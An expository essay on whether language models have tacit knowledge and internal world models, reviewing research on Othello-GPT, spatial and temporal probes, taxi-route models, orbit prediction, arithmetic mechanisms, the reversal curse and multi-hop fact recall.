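Most people follow grammatical rules they can't put into words. Language models also follow rules that nobody gave them. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Wright (2026), Hinton said that such a system has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine then asked how we can tell which rules guide a speaker if several sets of rules fit the same behaviour.

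The philosopher Martin Davies proposed an answer in 1990, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to language models. Davies distinguished three cases:

- A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks up a stored statement of it, as a database does.
- It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits. A network that tells cats from dogs may fit a rule about ears and another about pupils equally well.
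- It has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal factor is the common cause of all the behaviour that the rule covers.

One model might use the same internal state to answer every question about the Eiffel Tower's location, while another has memorised a separate answer to each. Both answer "Paris" every time, so we have to intervene to tell them apart. The table shows what should happen in each model if we change whatever produces the answer to the first prompt so that it produces "Rome".

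| Prompt | Before | After, with a common cause | After, with separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to the city of | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Budding's argument that some language models pass is as follows:

1. A network has tacit knowledge if its inputs and outputs have meanings, inputs about the same thing share some property, and this property brings a common cause into play.
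2. The inputs and outputs of language models are words, which have meanings.
3. Inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors.
4. Editing one fact in a feed-forward layer also changes the answers to paraphrases, and leaves most other facts alone.
5. Therefore, at least some language models have tacit knowledge.

Davies thought that networks like these would fail the second condition. In the networks he had in mind, "coffee" has slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no exact property. Budding replies that similar vectors are enough. She may not need to loosen the condition for cases like "coffee", because a transformer gives a token the same embedding in every prompt. The looser condition matters mainly for different words with the same meaning, such as "toothache" and "tooth pain", and an edit with ROME failed to carry over between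 those two.

The evidence for a common cause comes from the ROME experiments, but an edit can succeed by outweighing the old answer. In that case, the edit gives the new answers a common cause across paraphrases, even though the original answers may have had separate causes. A better test would be to disable a factor already in the model and check whether "Paris" disappears in every wording. Budding accepts that researchers may not have located the common causes reliably, and that a single cause could extend over several layers.

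She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is usually thought to require a belief and a concept of what a capital is, but a key-value pair could pass the test without either.

### Four disagreements that experiments can test

The first disagreement is about whether the knowledge must have a unified structure. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single cause for all the cases the rule covers, whereas a connectionist can accept a patchwork of many partial rules. Hinton remarked that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws". Experiments can show which description fits better by testing whether models represent the workings of a game or a city.

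The symbolic and connectionist views disagree mainly over whether a model stores facts as parts that it can freely recombine. If it does, then once it learns that one person is another's mother, it should also be able to identify the mother's child. Hinton's network could only fill in the second person in a fact, given the first person and the relationship. He would have preferred a network that could fill in any part from the other two, but it would have been larger and slower to train.

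If a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, models trained on text should organise their concepts much as people do. On the grounding view, we should expect larger differences, especially for concepts that people learn through their senses, such as colours and smells.

The last disagreement is about how people and models learn. Hinton told Mounk that brains and models are probably similar at a very abstract level, because both must work out whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. But nobody knows how the brain does this, and it may not use backpropagation. By his figures, a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a life lasts about two billion seconds, which gives 50,000 connections per second of life. By contrast, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model had about 20 training tokens per weight. If people and models also differ in how many examples they need,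 or in what they forget when they learn something new, it will be harder to defend the claim that they have the same kind of knowledge.

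## Do models learn how a domain works or a collection of shortcuts?

Researchers usually use small domains whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street network, to test whether a model has learned how a domain works. A model has learned this, or has a "world model", if it represents the current state of the domain and uses that to work out what can happen next. It may instead have learned a collection of shortcuts that each give the right answer only in some situations. Both can produce the same correct predictions, so researchers have to look inside the model or test it in unfamiliar situations to find out which it has learned.

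### A board inside a network trained on moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. Nothing in the data described the board, the colours or the rules.

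After training on 20 million random legal Othello games, the model's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases. Memorising games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues left all games that began with one of them out of the training data, the error rate on games the model had never encountered was still 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. At the best layer, a probe with a hidden layer misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours",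 from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A direction that stands for black on one move therefore stands for white on the next, so a linear probe for colour can't rely on it. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best was 99.6 per cent accurate.

Probes alone can't show whether the model uses the board, so Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the altered boards.

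They got equally good results for boards that can't occur in any legal game. This is hard to explain with shortcuts that match sequences of moves, because no legal sequence leads to such a board. Nanda and colleagues produced the same effect more simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream.

Othello-GPT seems to use some shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, the model sometimes arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. By then most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves in late games.

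Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

### Maps of places and dates

Othello is far simpler than the world described in ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, an older family of open models. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes on the vector at the last token to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict dates. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained for names left out of the probes' training data.

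| What the probe predicted | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Position of places in the United States | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| Position of places in New York City | 21.9% | 35.9% |
| Year of death of historical figures | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| Publication date of news headlines | 56.4% | 74.6% |

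These figures don't yet prove that the model has a map. If it only has a separate direction for each country, the probe could supply the geography. It could learn from its training labels that places in Portugal are at about 39 degrees north and places in Norway at about 60, and then put every town in the middle of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50 per cent. Leaving countries out raised the largest model's error from 7.1 to 16.4 per cent. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence for a map in the model, because separate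 directions in the model for groups of countries could also explain the result.

They also found single neurons whose activity varies with place or time. When they fixed one time neuron in the smallest model at different values, the model predicted different decades to complete sentences about famous works that ended in "was written in 19". The experiment shows that the model uses information about time to answer questions about time, but not that it can calculate with its map of places. A test closer to the one for Othello would move Lisbon to Oslo's position on the map and check whether the model's answers about Lisbon's climate, neighbours and flight times also change.

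### Good directions and an impossible map

Predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

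They therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan. Their data included 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random walks. The models almost always predicted legal turns, and one model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

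One test gives a model two different routes to the same intersection, both heading for the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same turns after either route. The model trained on random walks scored 50 per cent, and the best model trained on shortest routes scored 10 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. It included streets that can't exist, such as one labelled north-west that runs east, and some that pass over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors didn't seem to be random mistakes made with a correct map.

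In a third test, they forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route.

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The researchers found the same pattern with Othello. A model trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. They also tested large language models on puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 21 per cent on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. These language models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence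 about current ones.

### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk model. Each intersection has its own direction in activation space, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

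They then did for the taxi what Li and colleagues had done for Othello:

1. They chose a journey on which the taxi was one turn away from its destination.
2. They subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one turn away but on a different side.
3. They checked whether the model chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position.

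It did so in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used the directions for random intersections. The model also represents many of the streets. When the researchers activated an intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets.

The impossible streets arise because the model sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on this map. It stores about 4,500 intersections in superposition, with most of their variation in only 244 dimensions. On unusually long journeys, the signal for the current position weakens and interference from other intersections strengthens. The wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model predicts a turn that would be legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Vafa and colleagues had tested journeys with a median distance of 32 moves, whereas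 training journeys began about 9 moves from their destination. Confusion between intersections may also explain why their comparison with random errors was misleading, since a turn that is correct for another intersection isn't a random error.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the model's representation of the correct position should help. When Beckmann and colleagues did this after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with forced detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so losing track of its position probably isn't the model's only problem, unless the correction was too crude to fix that.

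However, Vafa and colleagues appear to have been right about the models trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of the intersections in one such model and 17.1 per cent in another. A model with a poor map can therefore give almost perfect directions, as long as it can stay on the usual route. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most, because all the random-walk models they examined had far better maps than the others.

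The shape of the network also affects performance. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues (2025) substantially improved results on the taxi task by adding layers, but hardly at all by widening them. They also changed the test journeys so that a failure to plan far ahead wouldn't be mistaken for an inaccurate internal map.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

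Physics makes the difference between prediction and understanding easier to see. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for many other things:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

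The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that already represented masses and distances should learn this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers also gave a program the predicted forces and had it search for a formula that fitted them. For one sample of solar systems, the program's formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense and ignores the distance. It found a different formula for each of four other samples. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

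The orbit model apparently hadn't learned anything that made Newton's law easy to pick up. Its task didn't require the law, because an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also found a more basic problem in how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, a linear probe on the embeddings explained only 86 per cent of the variation in position. Without accurate positions, the model can't calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

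Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force. The reason is that a planet's next position depends on its last two positions and its acceleration a, which comes from the force. For a short time step Δt:

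next ≈ current + (current − previous) + a(Δt)²

Given many past positions, the model can continue the ellipse without computing the planet's acceleration. Given only the last two positions, it has to calculate the acceleration from the planet's distance to the sun. So a transformer can learn Newton's law, but here people who already knew the law chose a restriction that made it necessary for prediction.

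### Positions grouped by what can happen next

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful models learned to group together situations with the same possible next moves. When the researchers trained Othello models to output the whole board, the models often predicted a board that was wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

The taxi model shows that such grouping can coexist with a detailed map. In 91 per cent of cases, an intersection's direction was closest to the average for the group with the same legal turns, yet the model could still tell almost all intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues think the grouping helps, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns will still make a legal turn.

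Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that training by gradient descent usually produces disorganised knowledge. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that networks split a single concept into unconnected pieces, and that these pieces affect behaviour that should be independent of them. For example, a language model might learn separately that German politicians and German footballers speak German, and changing one of these pieces might alter its answers about cooking.

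The evidence for this hypothesis comes from small networks that generate images, so it is unclear how far the hypothesis applies to transformers. The taxi model trained on random walks fits it only in part. Its representations of different intersections interfere with one another, as the hypothesis predicts, but it represents each intersection with the same direction whichever route the taxi took, which the hypothesis does not predict.

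### Two accounts of one sum

Addition is a useful test case because researchers have explained it in both ways. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each follow simple rules. One neuron promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". They classify one of its rules as being about the result's digits and the other as being about the range the result falls in. No single neuron of this kind can add, but together their rules can single out the right answer. The invented scores below show this for 27 + 38.

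| Candidate | Rule: ends in 5 | Rule: between 60 and 69 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a single procedure instead, called the Clock algorithm. The model represents each number as a point on a helix, which combines a line with circles. In the model they analysed in most detail, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 convert the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. Layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then read the answer from it. They found evidence of a helix for the sum in three models.

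A circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, shows how this works for the last digit of 27 + 38:

| Number | Last digit | Angle | Point on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| 38 | 8 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 65 | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. The model can't get this result by adding the two points, because their sum, (0, −1.9), lies in the direction of 270 degrees. It has to multiply their coordinates:

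cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 252 and 288 degrees, this gives −0.31 × 0.31 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about −1, which is the first coordinate for the digit 5. A second circle with 100 positions could give the approximate size of the answer. On that circle, 65 is only 3.6 degrees from 64 and 66, so a small error could produce the wrong number, but a rough position is enough to identify the answer when combined with the last digit.

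The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because both can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has the input vector (−1, 0) and becomes active when the dot product of that vector with the sum's position on a circle is above 0.9. The dot product is 1 for sums that end in 5, 0.81 for those that end in 4 or 6, and lower for all others, so the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as one of many rules, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as the last step of the Clock algorithm.

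They differ on what comes before these neurons. In the Clock account, all the rules depend on one representation of the sum. In a pure collection of rules, some neurons might respond directly to the two numbers, for instance when one is in the twenties and the other in the thirties, and the model would arrive at 65 only by combining the neurons' outputs. By Davies's standard of a common cause, only a model that fits the Clock account would have tacit knowledge of addition.

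We can test whether the neurons share a representation of the sum by replacing the helix for 65 with the helix for 72. Neurons that use the helix should switch to 72, while any that respond directly to 27 and 38 should continue to support 65. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix for the sum has a strong causal effect on the answer, which favours a shared representation. But the model could still have additional rules that bypass the helix, much as Othello-GPT seems to have shortcuts that bypass its representation of the board.

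### What would count as a unified model

These researchers reach different conclusions partly because they set different standards. Beckmann and colleagues, drawing on philosophy, require that the parts of a model's representation correspond to the parts of the domain and their relations, and that the model use this correspondence. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model at least mostly meet both conditions. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues required a model to treat every route to the same place alike, which the taxi model did only in part. In 2025, they required a model to apply what it had learned to new tasks, which the orbit model failed to do.

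The stricter standards are useful for deciding whether to rely on a model in an unfamiliar situation, but they are too strict as a definition of knowing a domain, because people would often fail them too. Someone keeping track of 60 turns without a map would probably lose their place, and we wouldn't conclude that they had imagined streets that don't exist. Kepler couldn't have passed the test on forces, although he knew a great deal about orbits. People also mix general methods with shortcuts. We can add 27 and 38 by carrying the one, but we may also notice that the answer has to end in 5 and be a little less than 70.

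## Can a stored fact be reversed and combined with others?

Someone who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can usually name Pfeiffer's son. If they also know who her parents are, they can work out who Cruise's maternal grandparents are. Language models often fail to reverse a fact stored in their weights, although they easily reverse one in the prompt. They are better at combining facts, especially when they can write out the intermediate steps.

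### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, so it couldn't already have learned the facts. For 30 people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The training text also included 30 facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion weights, answered correctly.

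| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match and was therefore stricter for descriptions than for names. The scoring doesn't explain the zeros as well. When the researchers gave the model a description that had always followed the name in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training text, so the model hadn't learned even a weak link from the description to the name. Larger models, more data and other training settings didn't help. But when the prompt contained the statement, along with three solved examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it in at least 96 per cent of cases.

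Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal personal information. However, Llama models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

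These models are now old, but a newer one has the same problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B, an open model from 2025, on new facts with the ordinary next-token loss. Its accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero.

### Why training stores one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure with a model that consists of a single matrix Θ. The score for name y after name x is:

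score = xᵀΘy

If each name's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, Θ contains a separate number for every ordered pair of names. Suppose the names are Cruise, Pfeiffer and Merkel, all scores start at zero, and the model takes one training step on "Cruise → Pfeiffer" with a step size of 3. Each name starts with a probability of 1/3, so the errors are 1/3 for Cruise, −2/3 for Pfeiffer and 1/3 for Merkel. The step changes only the row for Cruise, the name in the prompt.

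| Name in the prompt | Score for Cruise | Score for Pfeiffer | Score for Merkel | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.91 |
| Pfeiffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The reverse fact depends on Pfeiffer's row, which is still all zeros. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for random vectors with enough dimensions. The error on the original fact falls almost to zero while the error on the reversed fact stays high, even if all the other pairs in the training data appear in both directions. A loss function that treated the two directions alike would avoid this, but training on "John is tall" would then also teach the model to write "tall is John".

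A full transformer does process the words "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" during training, but only to predict the text that follows them. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about Pfeiffer to the model's representation of Cruise, while the loss does not reward adding information about Cruise to its representation of Pfeiffer. We would expect this if the weights hold key-value pairs, with Cruise as the key and Pfeiffer as the value. It fits less well with the kind of map that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, where a pair's score is the dot product of two embeddings and so is the same in both directions.

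Berglund and colleagues also cite evidence from ordinary pretraining by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training texts influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. Texts in which A came before B influenced whether a model predicted B after A far more than texts in which B came before A did.

### Repairing the failure

The most direct fix is to train on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, but kept names intact. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother 's Tom Cruise". These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

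Other researchers changed what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, and 0 per cent for Llama. The reversal problem is also less severe in masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary language models, whose training on "A is B" directly rewards only predicting B from A.

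Coda-Forno and colleagues examined why such methods work. They compared training a model to predict hidden words with a version for ordinary language models, in which the model reads a sentence with some words hidden and then predicts the complete sentence. They also tried both methods without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for.

| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Predicting the complete sentence | Either method, if the name is never hidden |
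|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The zeros in the table show that both methods work only if the model sometimes has to predict the name from the description, which amounts to practising the reverse direction. The first two columns aren't a direct comparison of the methods, because in the last two rows the researchers used BERT for one and Gemma for the other.

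Even a model that answers in both directions may have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the feed-forward activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found that the two remained far apart. They also trained linear probes to tell whether a difference in activations came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and some other fact. In each type of model, the probe failed for at least one kind of unrelated or loosely related fact. They conclude that the models probably store each direction separately, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection. This counts against the symbolic view's prediction that the models store facts as parts they can freely recombine.

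One recent repair does without the missing direction altogether. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples, using questions and answers equivalent to these sentences:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The researchers repeated this one six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
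- The name of Bob is Bob.

No example requires the model to name Alice after reading "Bob". But the model has learned who the wife of "Alice's husband" is, and it can apply this to Bob because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now lead to the same name. Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose to about 50 per cent, compared with zero after training on the original facts alone.

The effect is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when each "name" was a one-token number, but only 10 per cent for names of three tokens. The model also tended to copy the name from the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second sentence with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal. So a model with ordinary next-token training can generalise to the reverse direction, but so far only with carefully chosen training sentences.

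### Memorising a text without learning its facts

A model can even fail on questions in the original direction. In earlier experiments with biographies of invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each biography appeared in only one wording, models could memorise it and still fail to answer questions about it. Training on questions and answers about some of the people did little to help with the rest. When the biographies appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the models could usually answer the questions.

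This is again because the stored fact depends on the input that came before it in training. Suppose every text about a person gives her date of birth, then her birthplace and then her university. To predict the university, the model can use the whole preceding passage as the key. A question that contains only her name doesn't produce that key. If the order varies, only the name reliably comes before the university, so training favours attaching the university to the name.

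Varying the wording of a fact in training therefore helps a model answer more questions about it, but doesn't let the model recall the fact in reverse if the name still comes first. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models they trained from scratch on varied texts completely failed to generalise in reverse.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

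In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving a model new facts. They either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on a set of statements or put the statements in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the texts in the prompt because very long prompts caused interference. They then measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

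The model reversed the facts about Berglund's celebrities almost perfectly when they were in the prompt. After training on the same facts, its accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because it always favoured names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description in the question. The failure therefore comes from both a bias towards practised answers and the missing link from the description to the name.

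The prompt's advantage makes sense given how attention works. If the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model can attend to her name when it processes a later question about the film. If the model learned the fact in training instead, its weights link her to the film only when the input contains her name. Cohen and colleagues found a similar advantage for facts given in the prompt over facts edited into the weights.

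The difference was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of 110 categories of animals and objects with realistic properties, but replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Trained models could reverse some of these facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may favour "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. It can get the right answer this way without having stored the reversed fact. When the training text stated only something's category, both methods had trouble with questions about its other properties.

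The researchers then put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of them, and added these to the training data. After training on this data, the model answered better than before, and in many cases better than when it had the facts in its prompt. The model could already make these inferences, but ordinary training on the statements didn't cause it to make them.

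### Combining two facts in a single pass

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to find the state and then its capital. Zhu and colleagues show that training on A → B and B → C changes the scores for those two pairs but not for A → C, so learning the two facts separately isn't enough. The model has to compute B and then use it to find C. If it can't write out B first, both steps have to happen within its layers.

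In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine stored facts. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features that represent Texas became active and, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates at the same time, so the correct answer doesn't depend only on identifying Texas first.

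Other questions fail because the model finds the first answer too late. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, then retrieve Yoko Ono. If "John Lennon" only emerges in a late layer, the earlier layers that could have added facts about him have already run. The researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and resumed the computation. This corrected many of the model's wrong answers, which suggests that it had the necessary facts but too few layers left to use them.

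### What chains of facts cost

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how large a transformer has to be to answer such questions. They again assume N subjects, R relations and random facts, but a question now chains k relations, as in "the mother of the wife of the boss of x". If the model has to answer immediately, they offer two constructions, each with k layers:

1. Each layer looks up one fact, so every layer needs a memory for all N × R facts.
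2. The subject's vector already contains the answer to every possible question about it, and each layer narrows down the choice.

The second construction needs a lot of space because each added step multiplies the number of possible questions. With 10 relations, there are 10 one-step questions about each subject and 10³ = 1,000 three-step questions. Each answer takes up about log N numbers, as with single facts.

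If the model can write out the intermediate answers, one layer is enough. It first writes the name of x's boss. That name becomes a new input token, whose embedding contains the answers to the 10 one-step questions about the boss. The model selects the answer to the question about his wife, writes her name, and repeats the process. Each person's vector has to hold only R answers, plus about k entries to keep track of the steps.

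The table shows approximate sizes for a million subjects, 10 relations and three steps. It leaves out constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Method | Layers | Dimensions of the vectors | Neurons per feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts in each layer | 3 | k + log N + log R, or 26 | NR, or 10 million |
| Storing all answers in advance | 3 | Rᵏ log N + k, or 20,000 | Rᵏ log N, or 20,000 |
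| Writing out the steps | 1 | R log N + k, or 200 | R log N, or 200 |

A fourth step would multiply the sizes for the second method by 10 but add only about one dimension for the third. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that when the model has to answer immediately and a token's embedding is too small to hold all the answers in advance, the attention and feed-forward weights must contain a minimum amount of information. For embeddings of intermediate size, they expect the true minimum to be higher than the one they can prove.

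The first construction also helps explain the failures that Biran and colleagues found. Each layer runs only once per token, so when a model looks up two facts in a row, the second fact must be stored in a later layer than the one where the first lookup happens. If it is stored only in earlier layers, the model can't use it for the second step. Writing down the intermediate answer solves this because the new token passes through all the layers.

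Despite these theorems, real models may be able to answer three-step questions without writing out the steps. The theorems require a correct answer for every possible chain of random facts, whereas real facts follow patterns and people ask about only a few of these chains. The theorems also show only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it. But in experiments with small models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that chain of thought and learned embeddings both made it easier to combine facts. They see their result as one explanation for why chain of thought helps models recall facts, which Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) observed in *Thinking to Recall*.

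### Knowledge that a model can put into words

A model may also use information for one task without making it available for others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) looks for the part of a model's activations that the model can use flexibly. The idea comes from a theory that information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many other processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

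They started with representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the vectors after the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. Given an activation vector h, the model's output matrix W then turns Jh into a score for each token:

scores = W · Norm(Jh)

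A high score for "spider" means the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce this word, now or later in the text. Hernandez and colleagues had used a similar approximation for one relation at a time. Here the same matrix applies to every prompt and gives each token its own direction in each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

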